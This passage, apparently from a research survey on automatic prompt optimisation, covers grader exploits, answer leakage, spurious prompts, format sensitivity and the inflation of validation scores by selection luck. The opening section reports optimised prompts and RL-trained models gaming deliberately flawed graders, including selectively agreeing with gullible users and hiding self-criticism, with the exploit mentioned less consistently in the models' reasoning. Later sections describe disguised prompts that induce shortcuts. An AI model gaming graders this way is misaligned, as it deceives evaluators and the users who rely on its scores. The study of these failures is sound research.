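GEPA has found exploits like this in environments with deliberately flawed graders. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint towards a wrong answer, and the grader rewarded the model for following it. In another, simulated users described unfounded beliefs, and the grader rewarded agreement only with users whose history showed that they trusted AI advice uncritically. In a third, the model built chains of linked words and then criticised its own work. The grading model read this criticism, so admitting a weak link could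 lower the model's score.

Most of the prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the exploit in plain English. One prompt for the simulated users told the target model to look through each user's history, then debunk the belief if the user checked advice with professionals and confirm it if the user followed advice without question. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which changes the weights to increase a reward, exploited the graders at similar rates but mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. Deleting the exploit from GEPA's prompts generally lowered the flawed score and improved the behaviour the designers wanted.

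However, a prompt can cause an exploit without describing it. Some hints took the form of a fake grading script, and telling the target model that it was a logic engine designed to work with a grading script made it copy the script's answer more often. If a model already exploits the grader unprompted, the finished prompt doesn't need to include that instruction and may look harmless.

An optimiser can produce such instructions even when the grader isn't deliberately flawed. Richter and colleagues print a prompt that GEPA wrote for programming tasks whose descriptions lacked important details. Hidden tests checked each program. The prompt told the target model to work out which conventions the tests probably followed and to make the program accept extra arguments so that it would not crash. In one task, the binary digits of a number could be numbered in two ways, and the prompt said the program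 should return "True" if either numbering gave that result.

The prompt also contained expected results from particular tests. One function, `topbottom_surfacearea`, had to return about 78.54 for the input 5, and the prompt gave 2πr² as the formula. But 2π × 5² is about 157, while the expected result is 3.1415 × 5². A program that followed the instruction would fail the test that the instruction was based on. The model solved 34.1% of the test problems with the optimised prompt, compared with 33.9% with the original descriptions.

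### Answers that leak into the prompt

*Answer leakage* occurs when a prompt contains the answers to the examples used to score it during the search. If the shop's prompt listed the eight messages with their labels, it would get all eight right but be of little use for other messages. Testing it on new messages would easily reveal the problem. Leakage is harder to detect when a model writes a new prompt for every input, because each prompt can contain the answer to its own input.

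Richter and colleagues met this problem in their method AGOPS, which searches for guidelines that help people write complete requests. During the search, a writer model stands in for the person. It receives an incomplete question, the reference answer and the current guideline, and writes a request for the target model. The guideline scores well if the target model then answers correctly, which is easiest to achieve if the writer passes on the reference answer. Without a safeguard, the search moved toward guidelines that encouraged this. One guideline told the writer to describe the key steps of the reference program, including its starting values, loop bounds and choice of comparison operators.

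Their safeguard compares short strings of text. Let P, A and Q be the sets of all six-character strings in the request, the reference answer and the original question. Then

leakage = |(P ∩ A) \ Q| / |A \ Q|

AGOPS takes the strings that appear in the answer but not in the question and measures what share of them reappear in the request. It discards the request if that share exceeds a threshold, which ranges from 0.25 to 0.45 depending on the task. The team set each threshold so that about 99% of properly specified requests would pass. The writer gets eight attempts, and if none passes, the target model receives the original question.

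The measure misses paraphrases and short conclusions. If the reference answer is a page of working that ends in 42, a request that reveals only the number shares almost none of the page's strings. AGOPS therefore also rejects requests that contain phrases such as "the answer is". Richter and colleagues report that the search still overrated guidelines under which the writer happened to leak an answer, although none of the guidelines included an instruction to copy one.

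Even with the safeguard, the guideline that AGOPS produced for incomplete programming tasks calls for the exact algorithm of the reference answer, including its loops and conditions. With requests written under this guideline, GPT-4.1-mini solved 87.6% of the test problems, 10.6 percentage points more than with the complete official descriptions. Richter and colleagues attribute this to gaps in those descriptions. One task requires the program to return "None" for an empty string, but its description never mentions this, so a person who wanted that behaviour would have to specify it.

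Leakage could also account for part of the gain. The writer saw the reference answers to the test problems too, and in a separate check, another model reconstructed the reference programs more easily from these requests than from the official descriptions. Richter and colleagues found no leaked answers when they inspected the guidelines, and they describe the test result as an upper bound on what real users could achieve. For programs, it is hard to distinguish specifying a task from giving away its solution.

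### When the prompt writer solves the problem

A prompt can contain the answer even if the model writing it never sees the correct labels. *GPS* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model that writes a separate prompt for every input. This model sees the input and is rewarded when the target model answers correctly, so it can solve the problem itself and put its answer in the prompt for the target model to copy. One such prompt, for classifying sentences as subjective or objective, included an example that closely resembled the input, together with the correct label.

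They tried two safeguards during training. In the first, a judge model reads each prompt and subtracts 1 from the reward if the prompt contains a solution. In the second, the system sometimes scores the prompt on other inputs from the same task, with a probability of 10% in the main version. A prompt that contains the answer to one problem is then likely to fail.

Batorski and Swoboda tested the resulting prompts on 2,000 new mathematics problems. The writer and the target model used in training both had 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), but the test also included larger target models. The last three columns give the gain over a handwritten prompt in percentage points:

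| Size of target model | Accuracy with handwritten prompt | No safeguard | Judge | Swapped inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 28.3% | +4.1 | +3.8 | +3.9 |
| 32 billion | 33.6% | +1.3 | +2.8 | +3.1 |
| 72 billion | 35.1% | +1.6 | +5.1 | +5.2 |

With the target model used in training, leakage did not visibly reduce accuracy, and the version without a safeguard scored slightly higher. The harm appeared with the larger models, which could have solved more problems on their own than the small writer could. Each accuracy has a sampling error of about one point, so the differences in the first row are not meaningful, but the gap of about 3.5 points in the last row is probably real.

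Each safeguard catches only some kinds of leakage. The judge receives the prompt but not the correct answer, so it works best when the prompt openly states a solution. In tasks such as summarisation, it is less clear what counts as a solution. One prompt that Batorski and Swoboda print for summarising a six-line chat is already close to a summary, since it lists the main points: an invitation to coffee, an enthusiastic reply, a discussion of the place and an agreed time.

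Swapping inputs works against leaked answers to individual problems, but not against a shortcut that fits the whole task. A prompt that bans the answer "unknown" would do just as well on the swapped puzzles. Batorski and Swoboda also acknowledge that the safeguards made the prompts adapt less closely to each input, although such adaptation is the purpose of writing separate prompts.

### Whether memorised answers explain P²O's gains

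Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *P²O* that leakage can't account for their results. Their method uses GEPA to help train a model on mathematics problems that it almost always gets wrong. GEPA searches for advice, called templates, that leads the model to a correct solution when added to these problems. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that it produces such solutions without the templates. On average over six other mathematics benchmarks, the trained models scored up to 8.2 points higher than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

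In the run that Lu and colleagues analyse, the optimiser model saw only a small share of the answers. They set aside 300 of the 1,980 hard problems as a development set, which works like a validation set, and GEPA drew its feedback from the remaining 1,680. Because the budget was limited, typically fewer than 300 of these entered the feedback, so the optimiser model never saw the answers to about 85% of the hard problems.

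They add that the final set contains only 15 to 25 templates, each at most 2,048 tokens long, for the whole collection of hard problems. This small size alone doesn't rule out memorisation, because 25 full templates hold about 51,000 tokens and 300 short answers at ten tokens each would need only 3,000. A stronger argument against memorisation is that the system does not match templates to problems by content, and that a memorised answer is useless for a problem that never entered the feedback.

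The development set filters out templates that merely encode memorised answers, because the optimiser model never sees the answers to those 300 problems. Lu and colleagues conclude that whatever survives must be a transferable strategy, but this doesn't follow, because the development problems come from the same hard set as the others. If most answers in that set were whole numbers, for example, "Give a whole number" could raise the development score. This instruction would need only a few examples and a few words, so the points about exposure and template size would not rule it out either.

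One of their own examples falls between an answer and a strategy. The problem asks for the radius of the smallest sphere that can hold four spheres of radius 1. Without a template, the model arranged three spheres in a plane with the fourth on top and answered 1 + √2. The template advised it to consider regular polyhedra and supplied a fact about the regular tetrahedron: the distance from its centre to a corner is √(3/8) times the length of an edge. The centres of the four spheres are 2 apart, so the model calculated

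2 × √(3/8) + 1 = 1 + √6/2 ≈ 2.22

The geometrical fact in the template supplies the constant that this problem needs, but it would be irrelevant to most others. The fact is true and reusable, and the template doesn't state the answer. If the development set includes another tetrahedron problem, the fact can raise the template's score there without being a general method of reasoning.

The strongest evidence against memorisation comes from the finished models. On the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, one model scored 21.5 and 11.0 points higher than its counterpart trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model was tested without a template, and GEPA had never used those problems to score templates. A few hundred memorised answers could hardly produce such gains. The result also counts against shortcuts that work only on the training collection,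 but not against those that rely on patterns shared by many mathematics benchmarks.

A further comparison shows that a template's development score is a poor guide to its value for training. Lu and colleagues ran GEPA once with the original model as the optimiser model and once with Kimi-K2, a much stronger model. After the first round, Kimi-K2's templates averaged 24.4% on the development problems, compared with 16.2% for the original model's. Yet at the end of training, the model trained with Kimi-K2 as the optimiser model averaged 57.9% on the six benchmarks, compared with 64.2% for the other.

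Lu and colleagues think Kimi-K2's templates elicited reasoning that was too far from what the smaller model could absorb. Templates full of facts and rules that suit the hard set but little else could produce the same pattern. Lu and colleagues' results do not distinguish between the two explanations. Doing so would require testing the templates' instructions one by one.

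## Gains that hold for only one model or benchmark

A search can also raise a score with text that, unlike the order-number rule, has no visible connection to the task. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for such text. One of their prompts for school mathematics problems includes an instruction to follow "the Directive of the Dim Lantern", in which a flame burns away fog to reveal a single step forward. With prompts of this kind, the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3-7B solved 89.7% of the problems.

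### Searching for irrelevant prompts

Batorski and colleagues call a prompt spurious if it avoids the task's vocabulary, its subject area and any advice on solving it, but still requires an answer to the user's question. A separate model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrote the candidate prompts, with instructions to leave out task content and general encouragement to be correct or precise. A filter then rejected any candidate containing a word from a handwritten list, which for mathematics included "number", "equation" and "calculate".

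The search follows the usual loop of scoring and rewriting and needs only the target model's outputs. It starts with 24 prompts that pass the filter. The generator then turns the five highest-scoring prompts into 24 new ones, and does this three times. The search scores each round's prompts on fresh training examples and a sample of earlier ones. From the prompts with the best training scores, it picks the one that scores highest on a validation set.

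The team used four target models and seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, medicine, science, general knowledge and murder mysteries. For comparison they ran seven ordinary prompts, such as a request to think step by step, and PromptWizard, an optimiser that writes prompts about the task. They also searched for one irrelevant prompt per model that would serve all seven benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy over the benchmarks:

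| Target model | Best ordinary prompt | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompt for each benchmark | One irrelevant prompt for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% | 34.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% | 73.3% |

The irrelevant prompts beat PromptWizard on three of the four models and nearly matched it on OLMo. They beat the ordinary prompts only on the two larger models. Even there the comparison is uneven, because each irrelevant prompt is the best of 96 candidates scored on labelled examples, while nobody tuned the ordinary prompts.

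### What the prompts still tell the model

Batorski and colleagues checked whether the spurious prompts were irrelevant to the tasks by comparing numerical representations of the prompts and the task descriptions. The prompts were about as dissimilar to the tasks as random text was. However, this comparison measures a prompt's topic, and a prompt on another topic can still contain a usable instruction. One prompt for science questions describes four figures marked A to D, three casting broken shadows and one a solid shadow, and asks for the letter of the figure with the solid shadow, as a metaphor for choosing the right option. The shared prompt for Qwen3.5-27B is more literal. It tells the model to leave out introductions and explanations and to give an option label or a value, depending on the question.

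Many of the prompts also demand short answers, which probably explains part of their success. The team capped each output at 256 tokens, so a model that reasoned at length could be cut off before reaching its answer. On the school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B scored between 47% and 83% with the ordinary prompts, most of which invite written reasoning. It scored 92% with prompts that ask for few words, such as one about a burnt scroll. A rerun with a higher cap would show how much of the gain comes from brevity.

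An experiment with gibberish fits this explanation. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on the science questions was 55.2% with prompts made mostly of strings such as "b9#yk-w3" and 54.4% with the readable irrelevant prompts. But the printed example also contains the plain English instructions "No extra text" and "Do not write more", and specifies the form of the final answer.

Format and brevity may not explain all of the gains. On the murder mysteries, Qwen3.5-0.8B performed close to chance with only the formatting instruction, and accuracy rose as the team added the other parts of the prompt. One prompt for MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, asks OLMo to be a baker and describe the dust on its apron. OLMo scored 38.7% with its MATH500 prompts, compared with 33.7% for PromptWizard and at most 29% for the ordinary prompts. The test set had only 100 problems, so the lead over PromptWizard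 is within the sampling error of about five points.

The same search can write prompts that produce a shortcut without stating it. When the team rewarded prompts for making the model choose option A, one result described a cave in which only the first breath forms a visible cloud. Prompts of this type made Qwen3.5-27B choose A on 99.7% of the science questions, compared with 92.2% for a direct command to pick the first answer. More complicated aims were harder to disguise. With this model, a direct command to give prime numbers worked 65.7% of the time, while the disguised version worked 15.4% of the time.

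### Moving the prompts elsewhere

Batorski and colleagues then took the prompts they had found for OLMo and tried them on other benchmarks. They conclude that the prompts generally transfer poorly and depend on a particular pairing of model and benchmark. OLMo's accuracy was as follows:

| Source of the prompt | School mathematics | MATH500 | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 89.7% | 37.6% | 37.2% |
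| MATH500 | 84.8% | 38.7% | 42.4% |
| Medical questions | 14.2% | 13.3% | 49.0% |

The prompts transferred well between the two mathematics benchmarks. The scores in the bottom row probably collapsed because the printed prompts for multiple-choice benchmarks all ask for an option letter, and a model that follows such an instruction will answer an arithmetic problem with a letter. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 0.13% on school mathematics with OLMo's medical prompts, which looks more like a wrong answer format than poor reasoning. The shared prompt for Qwen3.5-27B, which allows both labels and values, did as well on average as seven separate prompts.

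Moving prompts to other models reduced accuracy less than the team's conclusion suggests. The team tested OLMo's prompts for three benchmarks on the two smaller models. In five of the six cases, accuracy was one to five points lower than with prompts found for the new model. In the sixth, Qwen3.5-0.8B on school mathematics, it was 15 points lower. The small losses are weak evidence of transfer, though, because Llama's own irrelevant prompts had barely improved on ordinary ones, so there was little gain to lose.

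### Formatting

Changing a prompt's layout can also change its score without changing its meaning. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied details such as capital letters, the separator after "Answer" and the spacing between fields. The paper tested ten formats on each of 53 tasks with several models. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. A format that suited one model often did not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points under one format, it lost by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time.

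Newer models are often less sensitive to how a prompt is formatted. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares five ways of presenting the same text segments, including XML tags and separate user turns. Across the five, accuracy varied by 2.6 points with Gemma-4-31B and by 3.7 points with Qwen-3.6-27B.

Prompt format can still have a large effect when prompts are long. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested how well five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, recalled facts about invented places and creatures presented as Markdown, plain text, prose or tables. Recall stayed near its maximum up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between formats. The best format for one model and length could be the worst for another.

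Some of the measured prompt sensitivity comes from graders that match answers too rigidly, according to *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025). Mehta (2026) shows how this can happen in *Format Sensitivity Index*, which compares five ways of requesting an answer from four older open models. The gap between the best and worst request, averaged over seven tasks, was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76.3 points for Phi-4. When asked for a JSON object (a standard data format), Phi-4 began 85% of its outputs with the marks that open a code block. The grader could read only 2.8% of its answers and counted the rest as wrong. The 24-token output cap may also have cut some answers short.

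An optimiser could gain dozens of points on a benchmark whose grader rejects code blocks by adding "Do not use a code block" to the prompt. This instruction is part of the task if another program has to read the output. If only the benchmark's grader is this strict, the gain would disappear with a grader that accepts code blocks.

An unsuitable prompt format can lower strong models' scores too. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five legal classification tasks with a standard prompt containing examples, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored above 87% on each. With a simpler prompt and no examples, GPT-5.4 got 143 of 154 questions right on one task.

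### Half the runs below the starting point

If gains depend on a model's existing tendencies, optimisation should help on some tasks and do little on others. *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods on Claude Haiku, running each method three times on each of four tasks. In 49% of the 72 runs, the optimised prompt scored below a plain prompt without examples. A search with no real effect could produce this split, since a prompt that scores best in validation by luck has no advantage on new examples.

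On HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated AI responses, however, all six methods improved on the plain prompt, by up to 6.8 points. If all 18 runs on this task improved, about 65% of the runs on the other three tasks did worse than the plain prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimisation helps only when a task rewards an output format that the model can produce but does not use by default. They recommend a ten-minute test for such a format before paying for a search.

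The consistent gain on HelpSteer2 did not carry over to the second model, Amazon's Nova Lite, where five of the six methods scored below the plain prompt. On another of the four tasks, four methods beat the plain prompt by 0.6 to 1.5 points. Many of these differences are small enough to be noise.

### Which edits accompany gains

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for patterns in individual prompt edits. They collected 19,803 pairs of consecutive prompts from three frameworks (DSPy, TextGrad and GEPA), five models and eleven benchmarks, and recorded how accuracy changed from one prompt to the next. Their main analysis used only the 2,095 pairs from DSPy, a toolkit for building and optimising systems of model calls. They used the other 17,708 as a rougher check on the direction of the results.

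GPT-4o rated each prompt on twelve features, such as clarity, irrelevant information and advice to monitor one's own reasoning. Gong and Wen then compared edits that increased a feature with edits that did not. These two groups may start from different prompts, so they gave each edit a weight:

weight = (overall share of edits of this kind) / (estimated share among edits to similar prompts)

If 40% of all edits add irrelevant information, but 80% of edits to long prompts do, then a long-prompt edit that adds it gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and one that doesn't gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. This weighting makes the edits with and without irrelevant information similar in prompt length, starting accuracy and other recorded properties.

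Twelve features and five groups of tasks gave 60 tests. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about three would pass by chance if no feature mattered, and eleven did. Gong and Wen then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings. It ranks the p-values and compares the k-th smallest with (k/60) × 0.05, so for two results to survive, the second smallest must be at most about 0.0017. Two survived:

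- Edits that added irrelevant information went with a change in accuracy 6.0 points lower than other edits on sequential tasks.
- Edits that added advice on monitoring one's reasoning went with a change 6.2 points higher on the same tasks.

Both results come from a single dataset, in which the model joins the last letters of several words. The check against simple text statistics is also less reassuring than Gong and Wen suggest. They use word count as a stand-in for irrelevant information, but on this dataset gains went with a higher word count and losses with more irrelevant information.

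Two more results survived in a separate set of 15 tests on inserted phrases. Phrases such as "make sure to" were associated with lower accuracy on mathematics, mostly on one of the two datasets. Requests to be brief or simple were associated with lower accuracy on both logic datasets.

### Why these are associations

The weighting can balance only the factors that Gong and Wen recorded. An optimiser model tends to add "make sure to" after a prompt fails, so the phrase may be more common in searches that were already going badly. In 24% of the pairs, the edit added both a phrase of this sort and a request for step-by-step reasoning. If accuracy then fell, the comparison cannot show which addition was responsible, or whether either was.

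Testing whether an instruction causes a change in accuracy requires adding it to a fixed prompt and running both versions on the same questions. Gong and Wen did this with only 25 school mathematics problems and a 7-billion-parameter model. A structured request for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 60%. In the optimisation records, edits that mentioned such reasoning had been associated with slightly lower accuracy on mathematics, though the association was not statistically significant after the correction. The experiment does not refute that association, because its added text differed from those edits, but it shows that basing advice on the association would be unsafe.

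A score combining these associations also failed to predict which kinds of task benefit from optimisation. On kinds of task left out of the calculation, it separated successes from failures with a value of 0.26, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Reading a failed transfer

A prompt may stop working on a new model because it exploited a quirk of the old one, or because it gave an instruction that only the old model needed. The ban on "unknown" described by Melcer and colleagues raised accuracy because Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave that answer too often. The same ban would lower accuracy on the same puzzles for a model that answered "unknown" only when that was correct.

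Good instructions can be specific to a model too. A weak model that mistakes the message about the smoking heater for a product question may need a reminder that a calmly worded question can report a danger. A stronger model gains nothing from the reminder. In *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026), which tests models on electricity grid calculations, one narrative format gave Gemini 2.5 Pro its lowest average error and Claude Sonnet 4.5 its highest. The format is very unlikely to be a shortcut in the data, because both models faced the same problems.

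The order-number shortcut, by contrast, does not depend on the model. Any competent model can look for an order number, so the rule would work on the shop's forms and fail on chat messages whichever model followed it. Testing a rule on a second model therefore provides no evidence that the rule is sound if it succeeds, and little evidence that it is a shortcut if it fails.

Failure on a second benchmark is more informative, but only if the answer format stays the same. The medical prompts in *Spurious Prompts* probably failed on mathematics because they asked for letters, which suited the medical questions. On present evidence, differences in answer format and in models' default habits explain more of the failed transfers than hidden quirks of the problems used in the search. Either explanation could account for the 15-point loss on Qwen3.5-0.8B. Repeating the search for that model on several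 separate samples of problems would help decide between them. If the winning prompts worked on one another's samples but not on OLMo, the two models would seem to need different instructions. If each prompt worked only on its own sample, the search would have been fitting quirks of that sample.

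## How picking the best prompt on a small set rewards luck

Selection luck can make a search appear to improve the prompt even when no candidate is better than the starting one, as with the twenty rewordings of the shop's bare request. The expected size of this false gain can be estimated from the number of candidates, the number of examples and the spread of the scores.

### The expected false gain

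Suppose an optimiser compares each candidate with the starting prompt on the same n validation examples. The difference on each example is the candidate's score minus the starting prompt's, which is 1, 0 or −1 if answers are marked right or wrong. If these differences have a standard deviation of σ, their average has a standard error of σ/√n, which is its typical distance from the true difference. When a candidate is no better or worse than the starting prompt, the true difference is zero, so any measured gain is luck.

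With k such candidates, the search keeps the one with the highest average. If the averages follow a bell curve, the chance that one of them lies more than t standard errors above zero falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). About k × e^(−t²/2) of the candidates should then lie that high. The best one sits near the point where this number equals 1, which gives t = √(2 ln k). The result is

expected false gain ≈ (σ/√n) × √(2 ln k)

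Giummarra and colleagues apply this formula to their SkillOpt run on mathematics problems with DeepSeek V4 Flash, where σ was 0.240 and the search checked 20 edits against 50 problems:

(0.240/√50) × √(2 ln 20) ≈ 0.034 × 2.45 ≈ 0.083

That is 8.3 points, more than the 6 points the search reported. σ is 0.240 if the edited skill file solved three more of the 50 problems and lost none. The search had twenty attempts, and even if an edit had no real effect, three changed results would all be gains one time in eight.

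The false gain depends much more on the number of examples than on the number of candidates. Quadrupling the examples halves it, while going from 20 candidates to 400 raises it by only about 40%.

The square-root term is accurate only for large k. Hu and Tang (2026) give exact values in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. The best of 4 equal candidates lies 1.03 standard errors above zero on average, while the approximation gives 1.67. For 20 candidates the exact factor is 1.87, which lowers the estimate for the SkillOpt run to 6.3 points.

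### Related and harmful candidates

The formula also assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, but candidates are often rewrites of one prompt and tend to fail on the same examples. Hu and Tang divide the error in a measured gain into a part that all candidates share, because they are tested on the same examples and compared with the same current prompt, and a part specific to each candidate. Only the second part can make one of several equally good candidates score higher than the others. In their runs it made up 44% to 60% of the variance, which would reduce the false gain by about a quarter to a third. Near-identical paraphrases would reduce it further.

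A second assumption, that the candidates are as good as the current prompt, is usually false too. Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on 600 separate examples. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites beat the prompt they were meant to replace.

Harmful candidates make an accepted gain more misleading. Suppose a single rewrite is truly 3 points worse than the current prompt, and the measurement has a standard error of 3 points. The rewrite will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases its measured gain will average 1.6 points, which is 4.6 points too high. The formula misses this error because it gives no false gain for a single candidate, since ln 1 is zero.

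### Two models and two benchmarks

Giummarra and colleagues tested how well such gains carry over to new examples. They ran the optimisers GEPA and SkillOpt on two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the optimiser model. The benchmarks were HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and MATH-500, which contains competition mathematics problems. Their test sets had 500 and 250 examples, respectively. The table gives test scores for a one-line prompt, the two optimisers and a handwritten prompt. MATH-500 scores are percentages of correct answers. HotpotQA scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 100.

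| Prompt | HotpotQA, DeepSeek | HotpotQA, Qwen | MATH-500, DeepSeek | MATH-500, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 81.5 | 82.2 | 85.2 | 82.8 |
| GEPA | 80.9 | 82.2 | 90.8 | 90.4 |
| SkillOpt | 75.3 | 78.9 | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| Handwritten | 79.4 | 79.7 | 87.2 | 86.8 |

GEPA's gains on MATH-500 and SkillOpt's losses on HotpotQA were still statistically significant after correction for the eight comparisons between an optimiser and the one-line prompt. On HotpotQA with Qwen, GEPA found nothing better than the one-line prompt and returned it unchanged.

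For the four DeepSeek runs, the team also simulated what luck alone would produce. They took the score differences between the chosen candidate and the starting prompt, shifted them so that they averaged zero, and flipped their signs at random. They did this once for each candidate, kept the highest average, and repeated the whole procedure 20,000 times. All figures below are in points:

| DeepSeek run | Examples | Candidates | Formula | Median under luck | 95th percentile under luck | Reported gain | Change on test set |
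|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | +4.4 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 6.0 | +0.4 |

The GEPA rows use a combined score that also counts answer format and completed requests. Of the four gains, only GEPA's on MATH-500 exceeded the 95th percentile, and it was also the only one that mostly carried over to the test set.

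SkillOpt's reported gain on HotpotQA was far below the median. If twenty edits had all been as good as the starting file, the best should have gained about 6 points by luck. The best gained only 0.8, which suggests that most of the edits were harmful. The accepted edit added an instruction to include attached qualifiers, such as answering "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". This matched a few reference answers in the selection set but made answers too long elsewhere.

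The simulation is limited because it treats successive candidates as independent and takes the spread from the chosen candidate alone. Giummarra and colleagues use it as a warning about small gains, not as a rule for accepting a prompt.

### A gain of 15.6 points that became a loss

The largest validation gain in the study came from SkillOpt on HotpotQA with Qwen. One accepted edit raised F1 on the 100 selection examples from 0.620 to 0.776, but the edited file scored 3.22 points below the one-line prompt on the test set. Giummarra and colleagues present this as their clearest case of a validation gain that reversed.

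Selection luck can hardly explain the whole discrepancy. The team did not save the data needed to simulate luck for this run, but with the spread from the corresponding DeepSeek run, the formula gives about 8 points. The edited file also scored about the same on the selection examples (77.6) as on the test set (78.9). The discrepancy comes from the starting scores. SkillOpt's starting file scored 62.0 on the selection examples, while the one-line prompt scored 82.2 on the test set, and a sample of 100 questions would normally be off by only about 3 points. Something in SkillOpt's setup probably lowered the starting score, and the edit may have fixed a fault that the one-line prompt never had. Running the starting file on the test questions would test this explanation.

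The loss also varied between runs. In an earlier run of the whole procedure with Qwen, SkillOpt produced a different file that scored only 0.3 points below the one-line prompt. The study otherwise ran each search once, so it can't show how often either optimiser succeeds.

### What the transferred gains consisted of

Giummarra and colleagues distinguish three ways a prompt can raise a score. It can improve the reasoning, so that the model solves problems it used to get wrong. It can improve the answer format, so that the grader recognises an answer the model had already found. It can also help more requests finish, since a request that times out scores zero.

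GEPA's prompt raised DeepSeek's score on MATH-500 by getting the model to finish its answers and put them in the right format. It corrected the answers to 18 problems that the model had got wrong with the one-line prompt, and introduced errors in 4 others. In 12 of the 18, the model had used up its 4,096-token limit without giving a readable answer. In the other 6, its answer was mathematically equivalent to the correct one but in a form the grader rejected, such as 106 instead of 106°. The audit found no case where GEPA's prompt corrected a visible error in reasoning. An instruction to give only the final answer in a box affects every problem, which may be why this gain stood out from the noise in validation and carried over to the test set.

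DeepSeek's SkillOpt file for MATH-500 contained general strategies, but also an identity about distances in a regular octahedron and a reminder about the 8-15-17 right triangle. The last two could help with only a few test problems.

With Qwen, GEPA's prompt led to correct answers on 22 problems that the one-line prompt got wrong, and wrong answers on 3 that it got right. One request timed out under each prompt, so timeouts do not explain the gain, but the gain does not prove that the model's reasoning improved. In the earlier Qwen run, GEPA's prompt gained 4.8 points, or 12 problems, but had 14 fewer failed requests than the one-line prompt, so that gain could have come entirely from requests that happened to finish.

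### How much validation scores exaggerate

Hu and Tang measured the exaggeration in a study whose hypotheses they fixed in advance. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds, with four candidates per round. The tasks were classifying questions by the type of answer they call for (TREC), sorting messages sent to a bank (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems. The final validation score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate examples when the validation set had 16 examples, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

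They found the same pattern in GEPA. With 16 validation examples, GEPA's internal scores showed a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, where the real gain was 19.2, and 18.8 points on Banking77, where the real gain was 1.2. When GEPA started from its own best prompts, its internal scores showed a gain of 25 points on each task, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. The gains that Agrawal and colleagues published for GEPA come from separate test sets, not these internal scores.

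Other studies show smaller gaps between validation and test scores. *SPLICE* (2026) presents another evolutionary prompt optimiser. In one experiment, its chosen prompt scored 59.9% in validation, compared with 54.0% for the starting prompt, but on the test set they scored 56.3% and 56.2%. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimised prompts gained an average of 7.9 points in validation and 5.2 on test examples. Twelve runs improved in validation. Nine of these also improved on the test set, and the other three each got one fewer test example right. The optimiser in that study also learned from the validation examples, so part of the gap may come from fitting them and not from luck in selection.

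### Why OPRO used no validation set

Yang and colleagues, who designed OPRO, knew about the problem but decided that it mattered little. They argued that overfitting does less harm when all candidates overfit to a similar extent. If every training score is 10 points too high, the candidate with the highest training score is still the best one. To check this on two tasks, they split each task's examples into equal training, validation and test sets and measured validation accuracy every three steps. Averaged over three runs, validation accuracy rose and fell with training accuracy. They therefore left out the validation set by default, though they suggested that a larger training set and fewer steps might reduce overfitting.

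The check shows that the search as a whole was improving its instructions, but not that the highest-scoring instruction was the best. The argument holds only if the errors are equal, and selection favours candidates with the largest positive errors. OPRO scores 1,600 instructions by default, using only about 50 examples on some tasks. With a σ of 0.240, the formula gives a false gain of 13 points for 1,600 independent candidates. OPRO's instructions are closely related, so the real figure would be lower for the same σ. Even so, luck could account for a good part of the 5% to 20% by which training accuracy often exceeded test accuracy.

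### Larger and fresher validation sets

The most direct remedy is to use more validation examples, but the false gain shrinks slowly as the set grows. Reducing the SkillOpt run's estimated false gain from 8.3 to 2 points would take about 860 problems instead of 50, and the target model would have to solve all of them for every candidate.

A larger set doesn't always lead to a better prompt. When Hu and Tang increased the set from 16 to 256 examples, the real gain on TREC rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller of their two main models, but they found no clear improvement on school mathematics. GEPA's real gains did not grow with the validation set either. Under a limit of 1,000 scored answers, GEPA found only three candidates with 256 examples and attempted a tenth as many revisions as with 16.

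If the extra messages came from the shop's two forms, they would only make the search more certain to choose the order-number shortcut.

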